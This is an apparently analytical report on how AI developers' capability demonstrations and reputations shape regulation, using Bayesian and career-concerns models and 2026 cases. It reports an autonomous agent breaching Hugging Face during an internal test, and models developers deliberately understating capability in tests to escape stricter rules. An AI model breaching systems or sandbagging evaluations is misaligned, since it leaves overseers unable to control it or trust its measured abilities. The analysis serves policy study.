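# How capability demonstrations by AI developers affect regulation and oversight

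## What a capability demonstration is and how governments can answer one

A capability demonstration is any act by which an AI developer shows outsiders what its systems can do. Developers often do this by launching products, publishing test scores, giving chosen customers access to unreleased models and briefing officials in private. The oversight response is whatever a government or other overseer does next, including nothing. A demonstration may convince officials that the developer understands its technology far better than they do, and so lead them to rely on its expertise. It may also convince them that the technology is too dangerous to leave in the developer's hands.

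In 2026 the United States government first sought to limit the release of a powerful AI model, then chose to rely on developers' own safeguards. In April the developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from general release. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, later previewed its GPT-5.6 models to officials, they asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, and the company postponed its planned open launch, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Yet on 29 September President Trump signed an accord with six AI companies that relies on the companies' own controls, audits and boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*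 (2026), noted that this lighter approach came while concern about the models was still rising. The models had not become weaker over the summer, so either something other than capability changed the government's response, or capability demonstrations can affect officials in more than one way.

### The forms a demonstration takes

Demonstrations differ in who sees them and in how easily a developer could fake them, or at least dress them up.

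A public launch is the hardest kind of demonstration to fake, because users soon notice when a model cannot do what the company promised. But it can still understate what the model can do. Launched models usually have safeguards, such as filters on requests, that stop people from using dangerous abilities, so the public may never see the ability that most worries a regulator.

A benchmark score is a result on a fixed set of test tasks. Anyone can read a published score, but when the developer runs the test, few people can check the result, and the developer chooses which scores to publish. Even an honest score does not fully show what a system can do, since a low score may reflect a weak model or a weak test. According to *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the hidden assumptions in AI evaluations, developers do not know what their systems can do until they test them, and sometimes still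 do not know afterward.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers could put in safety reports: the results of internal and external safety tests, accidents and near misses, signs of abilities such as deception or weapons development, and a detailed account of the safeguards. (A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time.) Lying in such a report is risky because employees know the truth. Developers can much more safely leave something out, since readers who never knew about it won't notice that it is missing.

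In a restricted release, only selected users get the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company gave Mythos Preview to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others. Everyone else had to rely on reports from Anthropic and its partners. The partners could test the claims on their own software, though they also stood to gain from up to $100 million in free use. For flaws not yet repaired, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the full description of the flaw. Nobody can feasibly recover the description from the string or write a different description that yields the same string. Once a flaw is repaired and Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had that text in April. The hash does not show whether the flaw was serious, which outsiders can judge only when they read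 the description.

Only officials see a private briefing, so how hard it is to fake depends on their expertise. Kolt and colleagues want any government body that receives such information to have technical competence, secure systems, legal authority and independence. The American testing centre in the Commerce Department falls well short of that. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and in November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

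### Four things an audience may infer

An audience may draw conclusions from any of these displays about how capable and dangerous the system is, and how careful and honest the developer is. Danger depends not only on capability but also on who can use the system, which safeguards it has and how well potential victims can defend themselves, though a lot of public argument treats the two as the same. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk. This is one reason companies tie extra safety measures to capability levels. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, says that nobody yet has a good way to translate benchmark results into a level of risk.

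A test can provide strong evidence of a model's capability but weaker evidence of its danger, as one by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, shows. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute reported that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had managed. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute declined to say whether it could break into a well-defended system.

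Care and honesty are harder to judge than ability, because the audience has to assess the developer's motives. A restricted release both displays ability and serves as a precaution. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) lists gradual release among the ways to control who gets a capability. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison took Anthropic's restriction as a precaution and wrote that it "sounds necessary to me" (2026). A more suspicious reader could take the same restriction as advertising that few people could check. Both readers would think the model powerful but disagree about the company's motives.

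One event can also push the four beliefs in different directions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. The disclosure was evidence of high capability and poor containment, and arguably of candour, since the company reported the breach itself. Two days later, two members of Congress still introduced a bill to let the government shut such systems down, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

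To rely on a developer, officials need some confidence that it is careful and honest as well as skilled. They may restrict a developer because they doubt its care, but they may also restrict one they consider careful if they think its system is too dangerous for any private company to manage alone.

### How a demonstration changes a belief

A demonstration is evidence that changes an official's existing opinion of a model. Suppose that of every 100 new models, 20 can break into a company network unaided and 80 cannot. Developers announce the ability for 18 of the 20 models that have it and, through error or exaggeration, for 24 of the 80 that lack it. Only 18 of the 42 announcements are therefore true. An official who hears one should raise her estimate of the chance that the model has the ability from 20 per cent to about 43 per cent.

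Now an outside laboratory tests all 42 models. It passes 15 of the 18 that have the ability and, by mistake, 1 of the 24 that do not. Of the 16 models that pass, 15 have the ability, or about 94 per cent.

These steps are an instance of Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The official starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the model has the capability. An announcement is three times as likely if it does (90 per cent against 30), so the odds rise to 3 to 4. Passing the test is twenty times as likely if the model has the capability, which raises the odds to 15 to 1. Even dramatic evidence barely changes the odds if it is easy to fake, because it is almost as likely to appear when the model lacks the capability.

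The same official may also be judging whether the developer is careful. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and that 40 of every 50 careful developers would hold such a model back from general release, compared with 20 of every 50 careless ones. A restricted release then raises her estimate of the probability that this developer is careful from 50 to 67 per cent. She is now more confident both that the model is dangerous and that its developer is careful, and Bayes' rule does not determine which of these beliefs should decide policy. A developer's reputation is what an audience believes about the developer's hidden qualities, given what the audience has seen so far. In economists' models of reputation, the developer anticipates how the audience will update its beliefs and acts accordingly.

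Real evidence often has more than one explanation. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) describes a case in which dangerous abilities have grown slowly from test to test, and then new tests show much faster growth. Progress may have sped up, or the earlier tests may have missed abilities that already existed. The paper recommends requiring more extensive testing, which makes sense in either case.

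### The range of responses

Responses differ in stringency, meaning how much of a developer's freedom to sell or deploy a system the overseer takes away, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). In roughly rising order, an overseer can:

1. Do nothing, or ask developers to police themselves. This takes no legal power. Under the September accord the companies promised internal controls and outside audits, and they have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called this "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026).
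2. Invite voluntary testing. A US executive order of June 2026, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.
3. Demand documents and run compulsory tests. The European Union's AI Office gained this power on 2 August 2026. A company that refuses risks a fine, as Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, set out, and the EU's AI Act caps such fines at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Reputation enters the rules openly here, because the Commission has promised more trust, and fewer requests for information, to companies that sign its voluntary code.
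4. Decide who may have a model. In July 2026 the Trump administration began to dictate which organisations could use the newest models, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. The executive branch can also use export controls for this purpose.
5. Take a model off the market. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, part of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The same ceiling on fines applies to a provider that does not comply.
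6. Require a licence before release. In the United States this would take an act of Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe one such bill, the MONITOR Act, and another, the SAFE AI Act, that would place government testers inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release.
7. Order a shutdown, or forbid development without a permit. The bill that followed the Hugging Face breach would let the Homeland Security Department fine a company $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The proposed Ban Superintelligence Act would create a new department to issue permits for work on advanced AI, with prison terms of up to 20 years for the worst offenders, as Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reported.

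Courts can scale back a government's response. A federal court in California suspended the Defense Department's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to the security association ASIS.

The legal form of a government's response is a poor guide to how strict it is. The June order expressly withholds authority for mandatory licensing, and a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases. Hashim and colleagues nonetheless think the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalise what the administration already does. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, suggests a reason: a company may "volunteer" because officials hold undisclosed sanctions in reserve. A better measure is what a developer could release on a given day, and to whom. By that measure, the GPT-5.6 request was fairly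 strict while it lasted, though no statute backed it.

### Why cause and effect are hard to establish

If a government tightens control a few weeks after a striking demonstration, the timing doesn't establish that the demonstration was the cause, because nobody can observe what the government would have done without it.

Developers choose when to demonstrate a capability. If they wait for favorable moments and hold back when new rules look likely, the record will be full of demonstrations that met a mild response, and demonstrating will look safer than it is. Governments also sometimes influence the developer's decision. GPT-5.6 began as a restricted release because the government asked for one, so the restriction shouldn't be counted purely as the developer's own signal of caution.

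Other events can also coincide with a demonstration. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* recounts that the June order followed Mythos Preview, OpenAI's announcement of its own cyber-capable model, and months of argument inside the administration. The Defense Department was also already in a dispute with Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes the order as clearly a response to Mythos and other powerful models. That is plausible, but the effect of one model cannot be separated from that of the rest by timing alone.

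Officials who learn of a capability early may begin responding before its public demonstration. Anthropic was already discussing Mythos Preview with the US government when it announced the model to the public. A comparison of policy before and after an announcement will miss any such early response.

No single kind of evidence solves all of these problems. Economic theory can be used to work out when a stronger reputation for capability brings a developer more trust or more control, but not how large either effect is. Studies of older industries cover many firms over many years, so researchers can compare firms that were under threat of regulation with firms that were not. However, an oil company or a bank may not behave enough like an AI developer for the findings to apply. In a survey experiment, researchers can randomly choose who reads about a powerful model, so a difference in the answers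 shows cause and effect. But the effect is only on opinions, and officials answering a survey don't face the lobbying or blame that can come with a real decision.

Case histories examine the decisions themselves and can establish who knew what and when. For example, if a draft order predates a demonstration, the demonstration can't have prompted the draft. But case histories need documents, and in the American case many of those aren't public. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that in October 2026 the administration had still not published the framework under which it reviews new models. The benchmark used to decide which models the June order covers is classified.

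## How a show of ability builds a reputation: career concerns and signalling

Officials who watch an AI model break into a test network want to know what the developer's next systems will be able to do, and a good result is evidence about that. The developer therefore has a reason to make the result look good. Economists call this motive "career concerns", the incentive to act now in ways that will later make others think one is capable. They first modelled it for managers, whose future wages depend on how talented their past results make them look. Holmstrom's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) set out the standard model. He wrote it in 1982 to examine the economist Eugene Fama's claim that managers' concern for their reputations would often be enough to make them work properly, and found that this holds only under narrow conditions.

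### Holmstrom's model step by step

Let a developer take the manager's place, and let officials, customers and investors form the audience. The developer gives a demonstration, and the audience sees a score, y:

y = θ + a + ε

Here θ (theta) is the developer's ability, which carries over to its later systems. The effort a is whatever the developer does to make this one demonstration go well, such as choosing favourable tasks or tuning the software around the model. The noise ε (epsilon) is luck. The audience sees only the total of the three. The developer knows its own effort, but it knows no more about its ability than the audience does.

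Both sides start from the same estimate of θ, called m1. Holmstrom measures how sure they are of it by its precision, h1, which is 1 divided by the variance. The noise, or luck, has precision hε, and when hε is high, luck moves the score very little. He assumes that ability and luck follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, which turns Bayes' rule into a weighted average.

The audience cannot see the effort, but it can work out how much effort a sensible developer would make, a*, and take that off the score. What remains, y − a*, is ability plus luck. The audience's new estimate is

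m2 = (h1 × m1 + hε × (y − a*)) / (h1 + hε)

The developer's later reward equals m2, which it multiplies by a discount factor δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, because it has to wait for the reward. Effort a costs γa²/2 today. γ (gamma) scales this cost, and the square makes each extra unit of effort cost more than the one before.

One more unit of effort adds 1 to the score and so adds hε / (h1 + hε) to the new estimate, which is worth δhε / (h1 + hε) to the developer today. If it is already making effort a, that extra unit costs γa. It stops where the gain and the cost are equal:

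a = δhε / (γ(h1 + hε))

Liang (2022) derives the same result in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* for the special case where δ and γ are both 1.

If δ = 0.9, γ = 1, h1 = 1 and hε = 2, effort is 0.9 × 2 / 3 = 0.6. If the prior estimate was 3 and the score is 6.6, the audience subtracts 0.6 for effort and averages the resulting 6 with 3, giving the 6 twice the weight. The new estimate is 5. An audience that took the score at face value would have estimated 5.4.

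### Why the developer makes an effort that fools nobody

The audience subtracts all of the developer's effort when it judges the developer's ability, so the effort does not improve the developer's reputation. The developer therefore seems to have no reason to make it.

But the audience will subtract 0.6 even if the developer makes no effort. In that case the estimate comes out 0.4 lower on average, and the developer loses 0.36 in today's terms while saving only 0.18. It doesn't gain by doing more than expected either. Raising effort from 0.6 to 1 brings in 0.24 but uses up an extra 0.32. Holmstrom compares the manager's position to a rat race. He also mentions students who work hard for grades in a course that teaches them nothing useful. Their work is a waste for society, but each student still has to do it. Effort that only polishes a demonstration is wasteful in the same way.

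The result that nobody is fooled depends on the audience knowing how easy effort is for the developer. Suppose officials believe that γ is 1 when new tools have lowered it to 0.5. The developer makes an effort of 1.2, and the score in the example rises to 7.2. The officials still subtract 0.6 and end with an estimate of 5.4 instead of 5. Officials who expect more hype than there is will underestimate the developer's ability. Few officials can know how many attempts lay behind a published result, so both errors seem likely.

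The formula also implies that developers try hardest when the audience is least sure of their ability, and that their effort falls as the audience learns. In the example, the demonstration raises the precision of the audience's estimate from 1 to 3, and the same calculation for one further demonstration gives an effort of only 0.36. If ability never changed, effort would eventually fall to zero. Holmstrom therefore also studies a manager whose ability drifts over time, so that the market never finishes learning about it. That version suits AI developers better, since each new system renews uncertainty about what they can do.

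Outside scrutiny can raise or lower effort, as two of Liang's exercises show. If an independent laboratory also measures the developer's ability, with a precision of 3, the audience relies less on the developer's own score, and effort in the example falls from 0.6 to 0.3. If the outsiders instead only help the audience tell luck from skill in the developer's own demonstration, raising hε from 2 to 8, the audience gives the score more weight, and effort rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

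Effort in the example is 0.6 whether the prior estimate is 3 or 30, because each extra point of reputation earns the same reward. Effort would depend on reputation if the reward levelled off, or began to fall once reputation passed some ideal level. It would also depend on reputation if effort multiplied ability instead of adding to it, which is plausible for AI, since clever software around a weak model may achieve little. In Holmstrom's example of multiplied effort, managers work too hard if the market thinks them able and too little if it thinks them poor. *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (2025) adds that when effort changes how much a result reveals about ability, the audience's expectations alter the incentive to work, and the model can have several equilibria.

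### Spence's signalling

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) studies job applicants who differ in ways employers cannot see. In the usual reading of the model, applicants know their own quality. Signalling means revealing a hidden quality by spending money or effort on something that people without the quality would find too expensive or difficult.

In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Education costs the less productive workers 1 per unit and the more productive ones half as much. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studied would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would earn without studying. A more productive worker keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 and so studies. The employer's belief that educated workers are more productive is right, even though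 education has made nobody more productive. Any threshold between 1 and 2 works the same way.

Education works as a signal only because it costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost both groups half a unit, everybody would study to meet a threshold below 2 and nobody would study to meet one above it, so the employer would learn nothing. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) analyses how this can happen when people use AI to produce the work by which others judge them. AI lowers the cost more for less able people, and both groups may end up producing work of the same quality, which leaves the reader's opinion of them unchanged. A benchmark has the same weakness if a mediocre developer can cheaply train its model on the test questions.

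Holmstrom notes that later economists called models like his "signal jamming". In his model, the manager needs no private knowledge of his talent, and the market sees his action only through noisy results. In Spence's signalling model, the employer sees the education itself and infers the worker's quality from that choice.

### Which model fits an AI developer

The answer changes once the developer tests its system. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. For example, Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, and its hacking skill came from general training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Before the tests, Anthropic had to guess at this skill like everyone else, as in Holmstrom's model, but it no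 longer had to guess by the time it announced Mythos Preview. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, describe what worried Anthropic in its internal testing and give Mythos Preview's skill at building attacks as a primary reason for the careful rollout.

Developers can often choose whether to give a demonstration, which is another reason to think that they usually know something before they go public. In Holmstrom's model, a demonstration leaves the audience's estimate of ability unchanged on average, because good surprises and bad ones balance. The developer in the example would therefore spend 0.18 on effort and expect no gain in reputation. Holmstrom's manager has to produce results, but a developer can often decline to give a demonstration. One that goes ahead may want the sales, but it may also have already seen the result.

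Even after testing, a developer knows less than the fully informed applicant in Spence's model, because test results are an unreliable guide to how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Bengio and colleagues add that developers have incentives to withhold important information. Realistically, then, a developer knows more than officials do but less than it would like, so Holmstrom's model describes the work up to the first serious tests and Spence's describes much of what follows.

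Spence also assumed that applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest reporting. Leading AI developers are few and release new models several times a year, so a developer caught exaggerating risks having many later announcements doubted. That gives officials some protection against exaggeration, even when a claim takes little money or effort to make.

### Competence is not care

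So far the hidden quality has been ability, but a developer can be excellent at building models and reckless in handling them. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) uses the philosopher Karen Jones's definition of trustworthiness, under which someone is trustworthy in a domain if she is competent in it and would treat the fact that others are counting on her as a compelling reason to do what they are counting on her to do. A capability demonstration gives evidence about a developer's competence, but no direct evidence about whether it would respond to others' reliance in this way.

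Suppose an official gives a developer a 0.5 chance of being careful, and that 70 per cent of careful developers and 70 per cent of careless ones could give a certain impressive demonstration. By Bayes' rule, seeing it leaves her belief at 0.5, however impressive it is. Her trust can even fall if careless developers develop the capability sooner because they skip safety work. If 60 per cent of them can give the demonstration, against 40 per cent of careful ones, her belief drops to 0.4. These numbers, like those that follow, are illustrative.

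Spence makes the related point in a footnote that one kind of capability may make a signal easier to send while another does not. A very strong model is a good signal of ability because able developers can build one more easily. It may not be a good signal of care, since building one may be no easier for careful developers than for careless ones.

Developers also know more about their own care than about their models' ability. A company may have to test a model to find out what it can do, but its leaders have a fair idea of how much they will spend on safety and what they would give up for it. Spence's model therefore fits care better than capability, and a signal of care is conduct that a careless developer would have to sacrifice too much to copy.

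### What withholding a product reveals

Withholding a finished product could be a credible signal of care, because the developer gives up sales. Suppose again that there are 50 careful and 50 careless developers, each with a dangerous new model. If careful developers withhold with probability 0.8 and careless ones with probability 0.2, we would expect 40 careful and 10 careless developers to withhold. An official who sees a developer withhold should therefore raise her probability that it is careful from 0.5 to 40/50, or 0.8.

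But withholding can also serve as advertising. If careless developers withhold with probability 0.6 for publicity, 30 of them join the 40 careful ones, and the official's belief that a withholding developer is careful rises only to 40/70, or about 0.57. Releasing also does less damage to a developer's reputation, because 10 of the 30 developers that release are careful, compared with 10 of 50 in the first case, so belief falls to 0.33 instead of 0.2.

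The balance of costs and benefits moves careless developers from 0.2 to 0.6. Suppose that withholding costs any developer 10 in lost sales and brings it publicity worth 6. A careless developer will release, but a careful one that also values the harm it prevents at 7 will withhold. If the publicity is worth 12 instead, both will withhold, and the official learns nothing about care. The same happens if the lost sales fall below 6, perhaps because the company charges selected customers for access or lacks the computers to serve everyone.

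Strategic reasons for limiting access can also make a restricted release weaker evidence that a lab is careful about safety. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models an AI lab that can release a model to defenders before attackers get it, and the lab's equilibrium choice is to do so in 80 to 95 per cent of the simulated cases. That choice might also suit a lab with little concern for safety. If careful labs restricted release with probability 0.95 and careless labs with probability 0.8, seeing a restricted release would raise an observer's belief that a lab is careful only from 0.5 to 0.54.

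Withholding a model is still some evidence, since even 0.57 is above 0.5, and an official may know things that narrow the range. When a company holds back a model until it has safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities, as Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the official can ask what the company lost and gained by the delay.

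### Signals of good intent

Rosenstock uses the term beneficence signalling for all the ways developers can convey that their technology and their way of working are good for society. It covers statements of ethical principles, agreements to outside audits, and conduct that nobody meant as a message. She argues that statements alone are not enough to show this, because a developer that merely wants to please regulators can publish the same words as one that means them. Even sincere principles will be a poor guide to what a company does if nothing inside the company or in its market holds it to them.

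Her remedy is to look for signals that are hard to fake, and she contrasts two examples from biology. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it is agile, because a slow gazelle cannot do it. Poisonous frogs advertise their poison with bright colours, which harmless frogs copy. A signal that is easy to fake can still work if sending it requires a sacrifice that honest senders can bear.

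CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, sorts such costs in a brief on AI by when they fall due. A public commitment to test models "ties hands", because breaking it would be embarrassing. Spending on test facilities is a sunk cost from the start. Sustained verification is an instalment cost, which the developer keeps paying. Investment in models that are easier to interpret is a reducible cost, because the developer may earn it back later. Reducible costs are probably the weakest evidence that a developer is careful, because a careless developer that expects to recover the money has little reason not to spend it.

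Even a good signal can become less informative. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the withholding example, the more that officials and the press reward restraint, the more often careless developers will show it too, and the weaker it will be as evidence that a developer is careful.

Officials can make imitation harder by checking several kinds of conduct that have little to do with how powerful a model is. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) contains a rubric for such conduct, with items such as whether a company publishes the safety evaluations it has run and whether it has a named trust and safety team. A company would earn the point for a team that did very little, so an official would still want to know whether the team has ever delayed a release.

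## Why a stronger reputation for capability can lower a developer's payoff

In Holmstrom's model, a better reputation always helps because the market pays more to anyone it thinks is more capable. An AI developer's customers do the same. But the developer may also face a regulator who restricts sales of a model more if it thinks the model is more powerful. The developer's payoff can then rise with its perceived capability up to some level and fall beyond it. Economists call such a payoff non-monotonic, and the level at which it is highest is the developer's ideal reputation.

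### A regulator who reacts to perceived capability

A small model shows how this can happen. It is only an illustration, and its round numbers come from no data. Let m be the capability that customers and the regulator both believe a developer's system to have, on a scale from 0 to 10. The regulator expects harm in proportion to m. It picks a stringency r, from 0 to 1, to make this total as small as possible:

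(1 − r)m + 5r²

The first term is the harm from the use the regulator still allows. The second is what society loses when it cannot use the system, and this loss grows faster as the regulator gets closer to a ban. A small increase in stringency, r, reduces the harm at the rate m and increases the loss at the rate 10r, so the regulator chooses r = m/10, where the two rates are equal.

Customers would pay 5 for each point of perceived capability, but the developer can sell only the share 1 − r. It therefore earns

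5m(1 − r) = 5m − m²/2 = 12.5 − (m − 5)²/2

| Perceived capability m | Stringency r | Earnings with no rule | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 15 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 40 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 50 | 0 |

A slightly better reputation raises the price of whatever the developer may still sell, which adds to its payoff at the rate 5(1 − r). It also reduces the amount the developer may sell, which lowers the payoff at the rate 0.5m. At m = 3, the gain is 3.5 and the loss is 1.5. At m = 8, the gain is only 1, because the developer may sell little at the higher price, and the loss is 4. The payoff peaks at m = 5, where the gain and loss are equal.

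The developer's payoff falls only when the share it may sell shrinks by a larger percentage than the value of its product grows. If m goes from 3 to 3.3, the value grows by 10 per cent and the permitted share drops from 0.70 to 0.67, or about 4 per cent, so the developer still gains. If m goes from 8 to 8.8, the value again grows by 10 per cent, but the permitted share drops from 0.20 to 0.12, or 40 per cent, so the developer loses. Evidence that governments tighten control after impressive demonstrations would therefore not by itself show that the demonstrations hurt developers.

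### Why some developers would work to look weaker

*Horizontal reputation* (Bouvard and Lévy, 2015) puts a payoff of this shape into Holmstrom's model. The market prefers a middle level, x̃, of what the decision maker supplies, so the decision maker's payoff is a constant minus (x − x̃)²/2, where x is the level the market expects. The illustrative developer's payoff has the same form, with a constant of 12.5 and x̃ = 5.

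When the game lasts two periods, Bouvard and Lévy find a single equilibrium, in which effort in the first period is

a = κ(x̃ − m1), with κ = δhε / (γ(h1 + hε))

Here m1 is the developer's current reputation, and κ (kappa) is the same expression that gave the manager's effort in Holmstrom's model. It equals 0.6 with the numbers used there. Holmstrom's manager always makes an effort of κ, because each point of reputation is worth 1. For the developer, an extra point is worth 5 − m1, which is 2 at a reputation of 3 and −3 at a reputation of 8. A developer with a reputation of 3 makes an effort of 1.2 to look stronger, which subtracts 0.72 from its payoff. One with a reputation of 8 makes an effort of 1.8 to look weaker, which subtracts 1.62. One with a reputation of 5 makes no effort in either direction.

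A developer could look weaker by choosing harder test tasks, leaving out the software that gets the most from a model, or selling a version with some abilities removed. Bouvard and Lévy's own example is a newspaper, which will investigate harder if readers suspect it of serving its advertisers. If it seems too impartial, it has a reason to investigate less and may cover up sensitive information.

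As in Holmstrom's model, the effort doesn't mislead the audience, which expects a developer at 8 to understate its result by 1.8 and adds 1.8 back. If the developer demonstrated straightforwardly, the audience would still add 1.8, and its estimate would rise to 9.2 on average. The higher estimate would lower the developer's payoff by about 3.9 in present value, while avoiding the effort of understating would raise it by only 1.62. So a developer may hold back simply because officials assume that every developer at its level does.

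Surprises also lower this developer's average payoff, but not that of Holmstrom's manager. Suppose a test is equally likely to raise or lower a reputation of 8 by one point. The developer's payoff will be 4.5 if its reputation rises and 10.5 if it falls, an average of 7.5, compared with 8 before the test. A developer that must answer to a regulator thus has some reason to avoid even a fair test if it cannot predict the result, and this may affect whether it stays silent.

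### When the correction goes too far

In the long-run version of the model, ability drifts and the game never ends. The market also pays for the level it expects to receive, ability plus effort, so toning a product down changes what people get as well as what they believe. For a developer, that would mean releasing a tamer system and facing a lighter rule because of it. Bouvard and Lévy show that a steady κ must satisfy

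γκ = K × δ(1 − λ)/(1 − δλ), where K = (1 − κ)² + γκ²

λ (lambda) is the weight that the audience keeps on its old estimate after each new result. K measures how much of the loss from having the wrong reputation remains once the developer has reacted to it, counting the cost of the reaction. A developer that makes no effort has K = 1.

This equation has two solutions. With δ = 0.9, γ = 1 and λ = 1/3, they are about 0.44 and 1.15. For a developer with a reputation of 8, leaving aside the cost of later surprises, they give:

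| Behaviour | κ | Level it delivers on average | Payoff per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concern for reputation | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Moderate correction | 0.44 | 6.7 | 10.2 |
| Overshooting | 1.15 | 4.6 | 6.5 |

In the moderate equilibrium, concern for reputation helps the developer because it makes the tamer product believable. In the overshooting equilibrium, the developer goes past the ideal and is worse off than if it did not care about its reputation. This equilibrium also reverses the usual order of performance, since a developer with a reputation of 3 would deliver 5.3 on average, more than the 4.6 from the developer with a reputation of 8.

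Both can be equilibria because the developer's behaviour today depends on how it expects to behave later. If it expects to overreact to every future departure from its ideal reputation, those departures will greatly reduce its payoff, so it is better off correcting hard now. A mild correction is enough if it expects to react mildly later, because departures will then reduce its payoff less.

The overshooting result is fragile, though, so it is better read as something that could happen to a developer than as a forecast. Bouvard and Lévy find that any version of the game with a known last period has only one equilibrium, which approaches the moderate one as the game gets longer. Even then, effort can be excessive if it reduces the agent's payoff only slightly. A later version, *Horizontal reputation and strategic audience management* (Bouvard and Lévy, 2017), adds that if the audience cared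 only about ability and not about the action, an equilibrium would exist only if effort reduced the agent's payoff enough relative to the discount factor.

Bouvard and Lévy also warn against basing policy on the two-period game. In that game, a more accurate test can leave the decision maker worse off, because it gives the audience's estimate more weight and so provokes more effort. In the long-run game, a more accurate test makes both equilibria more efficient. The two versions therefore have opposite implications for a regulator deciding whether to pay for better evaluations, and the long-run one seems closer to the position of companies that release models repeatedly.

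### Customers and officials as separate audiences

The example so far assumes that customers and the regulator hold the same belief about the system's capability. If their beliefs could differ, a developer would want customers to think its system strong and the regulator to think it weak. If customers rated the system at 8 and the regulator rated it at 3, the developer would earn 5 × 8 × 0.7 = 28, far more than the 12.5 it can get from any shared belief. The payoff would also no longer have a peak, because impressing customers alone would always increase it.

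*What is a good reputation?* (Bar-Isaac and Deb, 2014) shows that when audiences want different things, the return to reputation can be non-monotonic, and it is no longer obvious what a "good" reputation is. *(Good and Bad) Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters* (Bar-Isaac and Deb, 2014) finds that concern for reputation leaves the agent better off in the long run than in a single encounter if both audiences see every outcome, but worse off if each audience sees different outcomes.

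The 2013 draft of *(Good and Bad) Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters* (Bar-Isaac and Deb) illustrates the mechanism with a manager who reports to a finance director and a marketing director and completes two tasks in each period. The manager is naturally suited to one director, but neither director knows which. On each task, the manager can do what finance wants, do what marketing wants, or compromise. A director values a task at 1 if the manager does what that director wants, 0 if the manager does what the other director wants, and v if the manager compromises. Each director pays the manager according to the value they expect from both tasks.

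Suppose v is 0.8 and δ is 0.9. A compromise lowers the manager's payoff by 0.3 per task, pleasing the less natural director lowers it by 0.5, and pleasing the natural one doesn't lower it. A manager with no reputation to build does what comes naturally and has an expected payoff of 2.

If both directors see both tasks, the manager can compromise on each. Each director then pays 1.6, and the manager keeps 3.2 − 0.6 = 2.6. The arrangement holds because a manager who stopped compromising would reveal which director they favour and lose the other's support. In general, it holds if a compromise costs no more than δ(2v − 1), which is 0.54 here.

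If each director sees only one task, the manager stops compromising. A manager suited to finance can do the task finance sees exactly as finance wants, at no cost and without marketing finding out. So the manager does each task the way the director who sees it wants. Each director knows that the task they can't see is being done the other way, and pays only 1. The manager ends up with 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, less than with no reputation at all. Working openly for only the director they are better suited to would bring in 2.

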